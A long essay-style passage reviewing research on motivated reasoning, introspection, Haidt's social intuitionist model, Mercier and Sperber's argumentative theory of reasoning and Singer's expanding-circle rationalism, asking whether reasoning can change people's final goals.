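Students who got bad news took about 30 seconds longer to decide that the test was finished. About half of them tested themselves again in some way, compared with fewer than one in five of those who got good news. Across this experiment and a third one, students who got bad news also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

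Everyone saw the same unchanging strip, so the students' behaviour must have depended on what they thought it meant. But most students expect to be healthy, so a bad result is more surprising than a good one as well as less welcome. Kunda had raised this objection to earlier enzyme studies, in which people with a bad result rated the test as less accurate and the deficiency as less serious.

An invented example shows how much expectations could matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students have the deficiency, and that the test is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether or not a student has it. Then 45 students with the deficiency and 95 healthy students will get a bad result, so only about 32 percent of bad results are correct. The other 860 students will get a good result, which is correct for 855 of them, or more than 99 percent. Even someone with no feelings about her health would have reason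 to repeat the test after a bad result but not after a good one.

Ditto and Lopez's medical experiments therefore do not prove by themselves that a wish caused the extra checking. The quiz experiment is better evidence for that, because the fact that a man will be your opponent is no evidence of how much history he knows. The medical experiments do illustrate how motivated reasoning can work without anyone denying what they see. Someone can accept that the strip has not changed colour and still look for reasons to doubt the test. After a good result, she may never look for such reasons and so never find out how easily she could have doubted that result too.

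### Mistaken explanations of one's own choices

Ruth told her brother that she was taking the job for the salary, but she had chosen it for the title. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed an explanation for mistakes like this that doesn't depend on people wanting to look good. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, so when they explain why they did something, they name a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

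In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice. When the researchers asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent,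 or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also tested where such explanations come from. They had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 percent of those who had read the passage said it had added to the emotional impact. Students whose version left it out later predicted much the same effect, so the readers could have been relying on a common belief about what makes fiction moving rather than on their own experience.

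Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people wrongly explain their everyday choices. They admitted, though, that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it. They also chose mostly situations where people had little reason to protect their self-esteem, so the social benefits that Trivers described cannot explain all of people's ignorance of why they do things. Ruth may mention the salary simply because people often take jobs for the money.

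*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is about. Suppose a shopper says she chose the last pair because it felt softest. She may be right that this impression decided her choice, and may not know that the position of the stockings produced it. She would then be wrong about the stockings, but she would not be rationalizing, because the reason she gave did lead to her choice. People's explanations are harder to defend in cases of choice blindness, where they explain a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) studied this effect in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*.

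### Haidt's six links

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Jonathan Haidt (2001) drew on Hume, Kunda, and Nisbett and Wilson to propose the social intuitionist model of moral judgment. He defined a moral intuition as a verdict that comes to mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort, and the person is aware of at least some of its steps. Haidt argued that intuition usually causes the verdict, and that someone who then has to explain herself behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

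The model has six links. Suppose Ruth's brother hears for the first time that she may move away.

1. **Intuitive judgment:** He feels at once that it would be wrong of her to go.
2. **Post hoc reasoning:** He looks for arguments to support this verdict.
3. **Reasoned persuasion:** He puts the arguments to Ruth. If they change her mind, they do so by giving her a new intuition.
4. **Social persuasion:** Ruth begins to feel that leaving would be wrong just because her brother and her friends think so, even if they give no arguments.
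5. **Reasoned judgment:** He reasons his way to a different verdict by logic alone, overriding his first intuition.
6. **Private reflection:** He imagines being in Ruth's position, and this gives him a new intuition that conflicts with the first. He then follows the stronger one or uses a principle to choose between them.

Haidt thought that moral judgment consists mainly of the first four links. He expected reasoned judgment to be rare, occurring mostly when the first intuition is weak and the person has plenty of spare mental capacity. A strong intuition may persist even when the person states a different verdict. He thought private reflection was also less common than the first four links, though philosophers might do more of both kinds of reasoning.

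Haidt counted reasoned persuasion among the main links in his model, though he remarked that moral arguments rarely persuade anyone. He thought reasoning could affect judgments when it passes between people. Ruth might answer her brother by describing what the job would mean to her, which could give him a new intuition, and he might then reply with something she had not considered. Haidt expected two people to move closer together if they are friends and at least one of them starts without a strong intuition. If both start with strong opposing intuitions, the exchange may push them further apart. His model leaves moral reasoning this social role, while implying that people seldom change their own verdicts by reasoning alone.

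Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative to theories that put reasoning first, not as an established fact. He said each of the four main links had good support in some areas of judgment, though not necessarily in moral judgment. For post hoc reasoning, he cited work by Kunda and by Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants mostly judged things like caffeine and stockings. His evidence about morality itself included moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a judgment after they run out of reasons for it.

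Haidt also pointed out that Hume later softened his view. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, reason is more like a respected assistant than a slave, although Hume still held that people's ultimate ends depend on sentiment. Haidt's claim was about how people judge, not how they should. He accepted that following moral intuitions can have disastrous results, for example in public health.

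### Beliefs, verdicts and final goals

If Haidt is right, human psychology gives some support to the tendency reading of the orthogonality thesis. People who reason better might mostly use that ability to defend judgments they had already made, and so might want much the same things as everyone else. Nisbett and Wilson's results also weaken the support that Müller and Cannon's reply can draw from people's reports that reflection changed their goals. Someone who reports this may only be giving a plausible explanation for a change that had another cause.

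But Kunda's account limits how far desires can control what people believe. She cited a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith had people describe a dull task to someone else as enjoyable and exciting. Afterwards, these participants rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with about −0.45 for people who had not been asked to praise it. They had persuaded themselves to like the task slightly, but far less than they had claimed. Similarly, Ruth may have to accept that her father is ill if the doctor rings with clear test results. Her concern for him may then outweigh her ambition, even if neither desire has changed.

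Most of the evidence is also about beliefs rather than final goals. The students in the enzyme experiment presumably wanted to be healthy throughout. Ditto and Lopez took that wish for granted and measured its effects, so they could not have learned whether reflection would change it. The stocking study is even less relevant to final goals, since nobody has a final goal of choosing the item on the right. These experiments show that a desire can distort reasoning, but not that the desire would persist if the person reasoned better.

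Haidt's model is more relevant because moral intuitions express what people care about. But people can change a verdict without changing their goals. If Ruth's brother imagines her situation and stops blaming her, he may be responding to a concern for her that he always had. Hume would probably say that one of the brother's calm passions had become stronger than his resentment.

The model also allows for deeper changes. Someone who spends years among people who care about animals might come to care about animals for their own sake. That would be a new final goal. But if it came only from social persuasion, it would not count against the tendency reading, because its direction would depend on her friends and not on her intelligence. Other friends could have taught her to be cruel in the same way. Reasoned persuasion could be different if good arguments change intuitions more often than bad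 ones do. Groups that reason well might then tend to revise their values in a particular direction, even if their members seldom do so alone.

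## The view that reasoning evolved for arguing with others

Haidt thought that moral reasoning could change people's judgments when they reasoned with each other, even if it rarely did when they reasoned alone. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber built a general theory of reasoning around such exchanges. They proposed that reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others with arguments and evaluate the arguments they hear. If they are right, psychologists who test people alone on abstract puzzles are studying reasoning outside its normal use.

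### Why listeners need reasons

Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it. Listeners who were usually deceived would stop listening, and then nobody would gain by talking. Listeners therefore have to filter what they hear by checking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning and whether the message fits what they already believe.

These filters can also keep out true claims. Suppose a neighbour tells Ruth's brother that his father is no longer safe alone. He hardly knows the neighbour and thinks his father is fine, so he has little reason to believe her. But she can ask whether his father ever phones twice in one day with the same question. His father often does, and the brother now finds it harder to keep thinking his father is fine than to accept what she told him. Her argument starts from something he already believed and shows that it supports her conclusion, so he can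 accept it without having to trust her.

A speaker can also use a bad argument to mislead. Listeners therefore gain by becoming good at judging arguments, and speakers gain by finding better ones.

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean constructing or evaluating an argument, which consists of a conclusion and reasons to accept it. People make most inferences, such as that a friend is upset, without having reasons in mind. On Mercier and Sperber's account, even the judgment that a reason is good is an intuition, so reasoning is one intuitive skill among many rather than a higher faculty that corrects the others.

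A speaker who wants to convince someone needs arguments for her own side. The theory therefore predicts myside bias, the tendency to find, weigh and produce arguments in favour of one's existing position. It also predicts that people will settle for weak arguments at first. When Ruth tells her brother that her salary will pay for better care, he may agree. If he objects, she learns what she has to answer, so preparing for every objection would waste effort.

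A listener loses by accepting a bad argument, and also by rejecting a good one that would have been useful. People who want to be well informed should therefore judge others' arguments more carefully and less one-sidedly than they produce their own.

People also reason when nobody is arguing with them. Mercier and Sperber think that people who do this are often preparing for an argument, as Ruth may have been when she spent her weekend collecting reasons to give her brother. The students in Ditto and Lopez's enzyme experiment are consistent with this view, since they could have given someone else their reasons for doubting a bad result. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber added that people use reasons to justify themselves as well as to convince others. When Ruth talks about salary, she is telling her brother that she is acting sensibly, whether or not the salary motivated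 her.

### Four cards, alone and in groups

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing 4, E, 7 and K. Each has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The player is told that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The player then has to say which cards must be turned over to find out whether this rule is true.

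Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the player can go through the cards looking for that pair:

- **E:** She has to turn it over, because there could be an odd number on the back.
- **K:** She can leave it, because the rule makes no claim about consonants.
- **4:** She can leave this too. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant, since the rule allows consonants to go with even numbers.
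- **7:** She has to turn it over, because there could be a vowel on the back.

Only about one person in ten chooses the E and the 7. People tend to choose the E and the 4, and they seem to do so because the rule mentions those cards, rather than because they want to confirm the rule. Evans and Lynch (1973) found that people make the same choice when the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, in which case the E and the 4 are the right answer. Mercier and Sperber think the bias enters at the next step, when people use reasoning to justify their first choice instead of checking it.

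People do better if they want the rule to be false. Dawson and colleagues (2002) used rules that attributed a stereotype to every member of a group. When the stereotype was unflattering, more than half of the participants who belonged to the group chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20 percent of the others. The logic was the same for everyone, so its difficulty cannot fully explain why people usually fail.

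Discussion helps even more. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that about 9 percent of students working alone solved the original task, compared with 70 to 80 percent in small discussion groups. In later experiments, discussion raised the success rate from 9 to 50 percent in one case and from 20 to 63 percent in another.

Groups may succeed partly because one member knows the answer and can persuade the rest. If 9 percent of people know it, a group of five has about a 38 percent chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of including at least one of them. That would account for much of the 50 percent result, but only about half of Moshman and Geil's. Mercier and Sperber report that in many group experiments nobody starts with the right answer. One member may see why the 7 matters while another sees why the 4 doesn't, and the group keeps the correct part of each answer.

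In transcripts of the discussions, most people changed their answer only after the others had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong, which is evidence against the idea that they were deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Extra motivation is not a good explanation either, since paying people for correct answers hardly helps.

However, groups can also improve without cooperative discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with auctions in which participants had conflicting interests. People learned the card task as well from the auctions as from discussion, and the researchers credited payoff feedback and pooled information. So the group results show that people learn from others much better than they correct themselves, but not that they have to exchange reasons to learn from others.

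### Rejecting one's own arguments

Other people's arguments may be better or worse than one's own, so a fair comparison between producing and judging arguments has to use the same arguments for both. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) did this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a version of the choice blindness method.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside someone else's different answer and argument, and could change their minds. On one problem the researchers switched the two, so the reminder showed an answer the participant had not given, and the participant's own answer and argument were presented as someone else's.

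When the researchers later described the trick, 53 percent of participants claimed to have noticed it. Among the rest, 56 percent had rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66 percent when their original answer was wrong and 41 percent when it was right.

A second experiment tested whether people had done better simply because they were seeing the problem again. Its 174 participants gave a quick answer, then looked at the problem again, wrote an argument and could change their answer. Of those who later missed the trick, only about one in five changed their answer to the crucial problem at this stage, and they abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. When the same arguments were presented as a stranger's, they rejected 69 percent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 percent of the arguments for right ones.

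Participants rejected more than four in ten of their own good arguments, but they rejected bad ones more often, which suggests they weren't merely distrusting strangers. The switch also made them disagree with the argument's conclusion, since they thought they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues argue that disagreement is what makes people examine an argument closely. If so, Ruth would probably not examine a friend's bad argument for taking the job.

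Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggested that the participants left in the analysis may just not have been paying attention, since those who noticed the switch tended to be better at the problems. Inattention could explain why the remaining participants missed the switch and why their first answers were poor. It explains less well why they judged the same arguments more accurately a few minutes later. But the experiments reveal little about how the better reasoners treat their own arguments.

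### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than logic problems, which few people care much about. Influential accounts hold that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs and will therefore resist counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the counterevidence had not been good or specific enough. Earlier research on corrections mostly had to use static material, as Dollman (2025) points out in *Debunkbot Analysis*, and static material such as a leaflet can't be adapted to address a believer's own reasons.

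Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, which argued against the theory and responded to their evidence. Others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, so someone who started at 80 would finish at 64, still inclined to believe the theory. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers found that the effect remained after two months. A fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

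*Science*, which had published the study, later issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Phelan explained that problems with the public dataset made some reported values hard to reproduce, and that the researchers had found that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20 percent. The mistakes do not seem to have produced the result, although the researchers did the corrected analysis themselves.

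Trust in the machine may have persuaded participants more than its arguments did. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes a preregistered experiment with 955 people, in which the effect did not depend on the messenger being an AI. But experts have authority too, so trust could still have played a part. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a more direct test, in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how they rated the arguments, much as a mathematical proof can convince a competent reader even if a scoundrel wrote it.

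*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the finding to beliefs tied to prejudice. Their team included all three researchers from the original study, so the new study is not an independent replication.

In the 2024 dialogues about conspiracy theories, the model always argued against the theory. The study therefore shows that committed believers respond to arguments, but it does not show that they would have resisted equally skilful arguments for something false. The logic problems are better evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

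### Reasoning without an opponent

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Mercier and Sperber's article with commentaries, and several commentators objected that people also reason for themselves. The psychologist Jonathan Evans accepted that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thought that people had since begun using it to work out the consequences of actions they have never tried. He noted that politicians have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the result.

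Mercier and Sperber replied that such foresight may come from imagination and simulation, which are not reasoning in their narrow sense. This defends their theory but does not refute Evans's main point. Ruth can picture her father alone at the stove and change her plans as a result, without preparing to argue with anyone.

The philosopher Keith Frankish suggested that people argue with their future selves. Ruth might collect reasons for her decision so that she doesn't waver next month, which would explain myside bias even if she had no one else to persuade. Mercier and Sperber answered that natural selection would more likely have strengthened people's resolve directly. Their answer is not very persuasive, because existing traits often evolve new uses.

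Two other philosophers, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran, proposed that private reasoning is a conversation people learn to hold in their heads, and that its purpose is to think things through. Mercier and Sperber asked why a tool for solitary thought would take the form of a dialogue, when computer programs can reason without one. But if people learn to reason by talking with others, their private thinking could keep the form of a conversation whatever its purpose.

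Another objection is that one-sided arguments persuade poorly. The psychologist Christopher Wolfe reported that readers preferred essays that raised and rebutted opposing points to essays that left them out. If myside bias exists to help people persuade, it should not make their arguments less persuasive. Mercier and Sperber replied that essay writing is an unusual skill. In conversation, the other person supplies the opposing points, so a speaker loses less by not thinking of them first.

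They accepted that reasoning has uses other than arguing, and compared it to the human foot, which people can use for running although it is better adapted to walking. They also granted that some people, perhaps including the one in ten who solve the card task alone, learn to anticipate objections and correct themselves, but they considered this skill hard to acquire.

### When discussion makes things worse

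When everyone in a group already leans the same way, discussion often makes their views more extreme. Mercier and Sperber think their theory explains this, because each member hears new arguments for the shared view and nobody has a motive to criticize them. They cite experiments in which discussion brought the views of people who disagreed closer together. Their claim that debate among people who agree is artificial is less convincing, because friends and political allies spend a lot of time discussing things they agree about.

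People can also be unfair judges of arguments they disagree with. Lord and colleagues (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with almost identical methods, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side rated the study that contradicted its view as much more poorly conducted than the other. This looks like bias in judging arguments, which the theory says people should do fairly objectively.

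Mercier and Sperber answered that the participants already had a position and were producing counterarguments, not evaluating the studies. That may be true, but then the theory predicts fair judgment only from people who have nothing to defend or who care more about finding the right answer. Unless researchers can identify these people beforehand, they could explain away any unfair judgment as argument production. The conspiracy dialogues are useful here because the participants did have a position to defend, and many of them still shifted their views.

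### Between advocacy and correction

Like Haidt, Mercier and Sperber expect Ruth to spend much of her weekend building a case for what she already wants. But they are more hopeful about her presenting that case to someone else. Her brother can find the weak points, and she can recognize a good objection even if she would not have looked for it herself. Bias can be useful in a group, because each person finds the best case for one option and leaves the others to test it. This depends on people disagreeing while sharing an interest in the right answer. Ruth's brother may want her to stay so that he does not have to take over the visits, in which case he would also be arguing for what he already wants.

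Like most of the evidence on motivated reasoning, these experiments concern beliefs rather than final goals, so they hardly test the tendency reading of the orthogonality thesis. But the theory suggests how argument might affect goals. A speaker has to start from something the listener already accepts, so Ruth's brother could persuade her that moving away conflicts with her concern for their father. If she had no such concern, he would have to find something else she cared about. Argument could therefore make each person's goals more consistent without making different people want the same things.

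Mercier and Sperber cite the abolition of slavery as a moral achievement that resulted from intense public argument. If abolitionists succeeded partly by appealing to people who already hated cruelty, they changed what those people wanted by extending an existing concern. Someone without that concern could have followed every step of the same arguments and found no reason to change.

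## The view that reflection can correct the drives it starts from

Abolitionists may have succeeded by appealing to a hatred of cruelty that their listeners already had. But many of those listeners had hated cruelty and tolerated slavery for years, so something had to make them connect the two. Rationalists think reasoning can do this, and can even lead people to conclusions their drives would never have favoured. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981).

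### The escalator of reason

Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that rises out of sight. Someone who steps on intending to go a few metres can find it hard to get off before the end. He used mathematics as his model. Counting probably helped early humans survive, as it may help baboons, which reportedly stay away from a thicket if four hunters go in and only three come out. People who can count will in time learn to add and divide, and they will discover fractions when a division doesn't come out even. Measuring land leads them to geometry, and geometry leads them to irrational numbers. Natural selection explains why people can count, but explaining how they discovered that the square root of two is irrational also requires the logic of numbers, since presumably nobody's ancestors left more children by knowing it.

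Ethics could have begun in a similar way. Like other social animals, early humans helped their kin and returned favours. Once they could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. Suppose a man takes nuts that someone else gathered but objects when others take his. His companions will ask why the two cases differ. They won't accept "because it benefits me", so he needs a reason that the whole group could accept. He tells them that he is a great warrior and that great warriors deserve more.

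A warrior who wants to win an argument about nuts may propose sharing them according to fighting ability only because he is a warrior. But the rule commits him to giving just as many nuts to anyone who fights as well as he does, and to taking fewer himself when he grows old. Singer thought that the need to sound disinterested gives ethical reasoning a place to start.

### From the group to everyone

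A rule that suits a whole group can still be brutal to outsiders. The Bible allowed Israelites to keep foreigners as permanent slaves, but not fellow Israelites. Singer argued that reasoning also leads people beyond concern for their own group. If someone accepts that "it benefits me" is no justification within her society, she will have trouble explaining why "it benefits my society" should be one between societies, because her society is one among many, just as she is one person among many. He thought this reasoning ends in the principle of equal consideration, under which decisions should give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone they affect, including any animal that can suffer.

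To apply the principle, a person imagines living the life of each individual affected and asks which decision she would prefer overall. In Singer's example, a son must choose between dinner with three friends and a visit to his sick father. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each friend loses 1 point and the son loses 2 if he cancels the dinner, while the father loses 8 if the son doesn't visit. The son's loss gets the same weight as anyone else's, so the total loss is 5 points if he cancels and 8 if he goes to dinner. He should therefore visit his father.

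Consistency alone does not take people this far. The rule "Everyone may put their own family first" treats everyone alike, yet it lets Ruth, the hospital administrator, care far more about her father than about a stranger. Singer would ask why anyone should accept this rule. If people accept it because it makes life better for everyone, they are already using equal consideration as their standard. If they accept it only because they like it, that is one preference to weigh against others. If they think it is true regardless of what anyone wants, they have to explain what kind of fact it could be.

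But a sceptic can ask the same questions about equal consideration. Singer answered that the principle relies only on the fact that people have interests and can take a point of view from which their own matter no more than anyone else's. That doesn't explain why they should act on this point of view. In a preface to the 2011 edition, he wrote that he had become more open to the idea of objective truth in ethics, which, if it exists, would explain why.

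### Beliefs that evolved drives do not easily explain

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason required people to count everyone's good equally, a principle known as universal benevolence. But it seemed to him just as rational for each person to pursue only her own good, and he never found a way to choose between the two. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argued that evolution helps to resolve this conflict.

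De Lazari-Radek and Singer were responding to the philosopher Sharon Street. She had argued that natural selection favours whatever attitudes leave the most descendants, so if it shaped people's moral beliefs, those beliefs could match an objective moral truth only by luck. They turned this argument against self-interest and favouritism. Selection can easily explain why people think they should favour themselves and their children, but belief in universal benevolence is much harder to explain this way, since people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children would tend to leave fewer descendants. They proposed that people grasp the principle of universal benevolence through a general capacity for reasoning, which evolved because it is useful for other things. As further support, they noted that leading thinkers in traditions as different as Judaism, Confucianism and Hinduism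 had arrived at similar ideas.

Roger Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, finds this agreement less impressive, because those traditions mostly base duties to others on social roles or reciprocity. He also points out that selection favours people who care about themselves and their kin, not pure egoists, so the belief that one should care *only* about oneself is about as hard to explain by selection as universal benevolence. Even so, he has come to lean towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's side, for a different reason. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants are prepared to waste something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give their own good no priority over anyone else's. The first group seems less rational to him.

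A more damaging reply is that universal benevolence depends on beliefs that evolution explains very well. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2014) observed in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the principle requires people to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To apply it, they need further beliefs, such as that pain is bad. Street had pointed out that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouritism, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, which leaves universal benevolence with little or nothing to weigh. If people may still trust their conviction about pain, parents may also trust their conviction that they owe their own children more than other people's.

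Kahane's dilemma is about which beliefs people are justified in holding, but whether reasoning can change goals depends on what causes the beliefs. On that question, Kahane granted the rationalist account for the sake of argument. In that account, an evolved drive makes people hate their own pain, and reasoning extends their concern to the pain of strangers. Trivers's theory suggests another cause. Someone who sincerely seems to care about everybody would make an attractive friend, so people could gain from believing in universal benevolence as long as they didn't often act on it.

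### From seeing a reason to acting on it

Singer accepted Hume's view that reasoning cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he thought reasoning can create the desire it needs. People built cars for transport and then found they enjoyed driving. Similarly, people who first reasoned impartially to justify themselves to others may come to prefer acting on their conclusions. He traced this preference to the discomfort people feel at inconsistency, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

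Singer argued that natural selection has not removed the tendency to make sacrifices for strangers because the ability to see why strangers matter is part of the general ability to reason, which is too useful to lose. But selection could have kept that understanding while making the motive to act on it weak, and Singer supplied some evidence that it did. Swindlers, for example, can reason brilliantly. When he wrote, blood donors in Britain were unpaid and never met the recipients, and fewer than 2 percent of donors in one survey gave self-interested reasons for donating. But 94 percent of the population did not donate, and many of them presumably reasoned as well as the donors.

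Singer also cited contraception as proof that reasoning can defeat the evolutionary purpose of a drive. It can, but people who use contraception still satisfy their desire for sex, so they avoid its usual result without correcting the desire. Singer recognized this objection and concluded that nobody really knows how far people can overcome the limits evolution placed on their altruism.

### Correcting and educating intuitions

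Haidt thought that people can override a moral intuition by reasoning but rarely do. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine replied in *Will the Real Moral Judgment Please Stand Up?* (2009) that a person's first reaction is not yet her moral judgment. She can notice the reaction, ask whether it is justified and refuse to endorse it. Suppose Ruth's brother feels that a daughter should be the one to stay with their father, but on reflection rejects the idea that such care is women's work. It would be odd to say he still judges that a daughter should be the one to stay.

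People may also be able to change the reactions themselves. Monteith and colleagues (2002) led white students to believe that physiological recordings had revealed a negative reaction to pictures involving Black people. The students felt guilty and paused before continuing. The researchers think that people learn to treat similar situations as warnings and so respond more carefully the next time. If so, a little reflection could alter many later reactions, and counting how often people reason before they judge would understate reflection's influence. But the students would not have felt guilty unless they already disapproved of prejudice, and the experiment does not show whether they came to disapprove of it through reasoning.

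The philosopher Peter Railton questioned whether intuitions need so much correction. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argued that they are often products of learning. People constantly update their expectations about what will turn out well or badly, and a feeling of unease can reflect a lot of experience. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Any reasons she then finds come after her verdict, as in Haidt's model, but the verdict was not arbitrary.

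The nurse will soon find out whether she was right, but moral mistakes seldom bring such clear feedback. Railton thinks empathy provides some, because people can sense how their conduct affects others. But a child in a slave-owning family would also learn from what the adults around him praised and punished. His intuitions could become well adapted to that household without becoming any fairer.

In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argued that people make moral judgments mostly by reasoning, much of it unconscious. People who see a man push a stranger into the road condemn him at once, but they would judge him differently if he had tripped, so they must have taken his intention into account. Haidt would call this verdict an intuition, because he uses "reasoning" only for conscious thought. The dispute is partly about words, but May's examples show that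 quick verdicts can depend on morally relevant facts.

May also posed a dilemma for anyone who wants to dismiss most moral beliefs as products of bias. The critic has to find an influence that is both morally irrelevant and strong enough to account for people's verdicts. Intentions strongly affect verdicts but are morally relevant, while a bad smell in the room is irrelevant but has little effect, if any. Self-interest is a better candidate, since it often has no bearing on who is right and may affect verdicts a great deal.

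### Learning from invented reasons

Even rationalization might improve people's thinking. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave the example of an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then explains what he did as though he had acted for a reason, he may conclude that heights are dangerous and start wanting to avoid them. His explanation is false, because he acted on instinct, but the new belief is true and the new desire is useful.

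Cushman thinks adults do much the same. Instincts, habits and social norms affect what people do without any reasoning. When they invent reasons for their behaviour and then believe them, they turn the information in those influences into beliefs and desires they can reason with. This differs from discovering a hidden motive, because the belief or desire may not have existed before the person invented it.

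The theory is meant to explain cases that impression management explains badly. Sharot and colleagues (2010) tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. The participants then liked the supposedly chosen place more, even though preferring Greece is unlikely to impress anyone. Because the sham choice revealed nothing about their tastes, the experiment also avoids a problem with studies that use real choices. Chen and Risen (2010) showed that people's ratings can appear to change after a real choice even if their tastes stay the same, because the choice reveals preferences that the first ratings measured imprecisely.

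Cushman expects rationalization to help on average because instincts, habits and reasoning share the same ultimate purpose, biological fitness, but that should not reassure Ruth. If a drive for status made her accept the job, she may infer that she values leadership for its own sake and start planning her life around it. Her new explicit goal would then have come from that drive. Because this kind of rationalization brings people's reasoning into line with their drives, it can pass on an instinct's mistakes as well as its useful guidance.

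In a commentary published with the article, critics doubted that the main benefit of rationalization is better beliefs. They suggested that it is useful largely because it makes people more predictable, and therefore more attractive as partners in societies that depend on close cooperation. If Ruth says she is taking the job to pay for better care and comes to believe it, her brother can expect her to spend the money on care. This holds even if her reason contains no information from instinct, as long as she sticks to it. The objection is strong because it explains why people would adopt the reasons they give even when those reasons are no wiser than their earlier beliefs. It fits the holiday experiment less well, since nobody was depending on the participants to prefer Greece.

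### Holding hypocrites to their principles

If people have to stick to the reasons they give, an insincere reason can still change what they do. This is how Singer's foothold would work for the warrior. When he is old, his companions can remind him of his rule, and he will then have to give up some nuts or explain why the rule no longer applies.

Dickerson and colleagues (1992) studied swimmers at a campus gym in California during a water shortage. They asked some swimmers to sign a poster urging others to take shorter showers and to answer questions that reminded them of their own wasteful habits. An observer then secretly timed everyone's showers. Those who did both tasks showered for about three minutes and 40 seconds on average, compared with about five minutes for those who did neither. Those who did only one fell in between.

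The experiment, which measured only one shower per swimmer, suggests that people sometimes change their conduct to match what they say in public. But most of the swimmers probably already thought that saving water was a good idea, so the procedure made them act on a value they already had.

People can also remove an inconsistency between their principles and their conduct by giving up the principle. When critics confronted American slaveholders with the ideal of equality in the Declaration of Independence, some defenders of slavery rejected the ideal. Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said in 1861 that the founders had been wrong to assume that the races were equal. This made his principles worse but more consistent with his conduct. The demand for consistency cannot by itself determine whether people will give up the practice or the principle.

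Singer acknowledged that a hypocrite could be consistent in private, with self-interest as her only real principle and moral arguments used purely to impress others. He thought most people would find this life uncomfortable, because they would have to deceive even their friends. But only hypocrites who know what they are doing would feel this discomfort. If Trivers is right about self-deception, many people get the benefits of hypocrisy without feeling any disharmony, so someone else would have to correct them.

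The economist Gunnar Myrdal described such correction in his 1944 study of race in the United States, which Singer quotes at length. Myrdal observed that people dispute each other's rationalizations, and that one side tends to appeal to general ideals that both accept. He thought that these disputes were gradually weakening racist attitudes. This can happen only if the people who notice an inconsistency have enough power to demand an answer. Enslaved people could see the contradiction between slavery and equality as well as anyone, but they could seldom make slaveholders respond to it.

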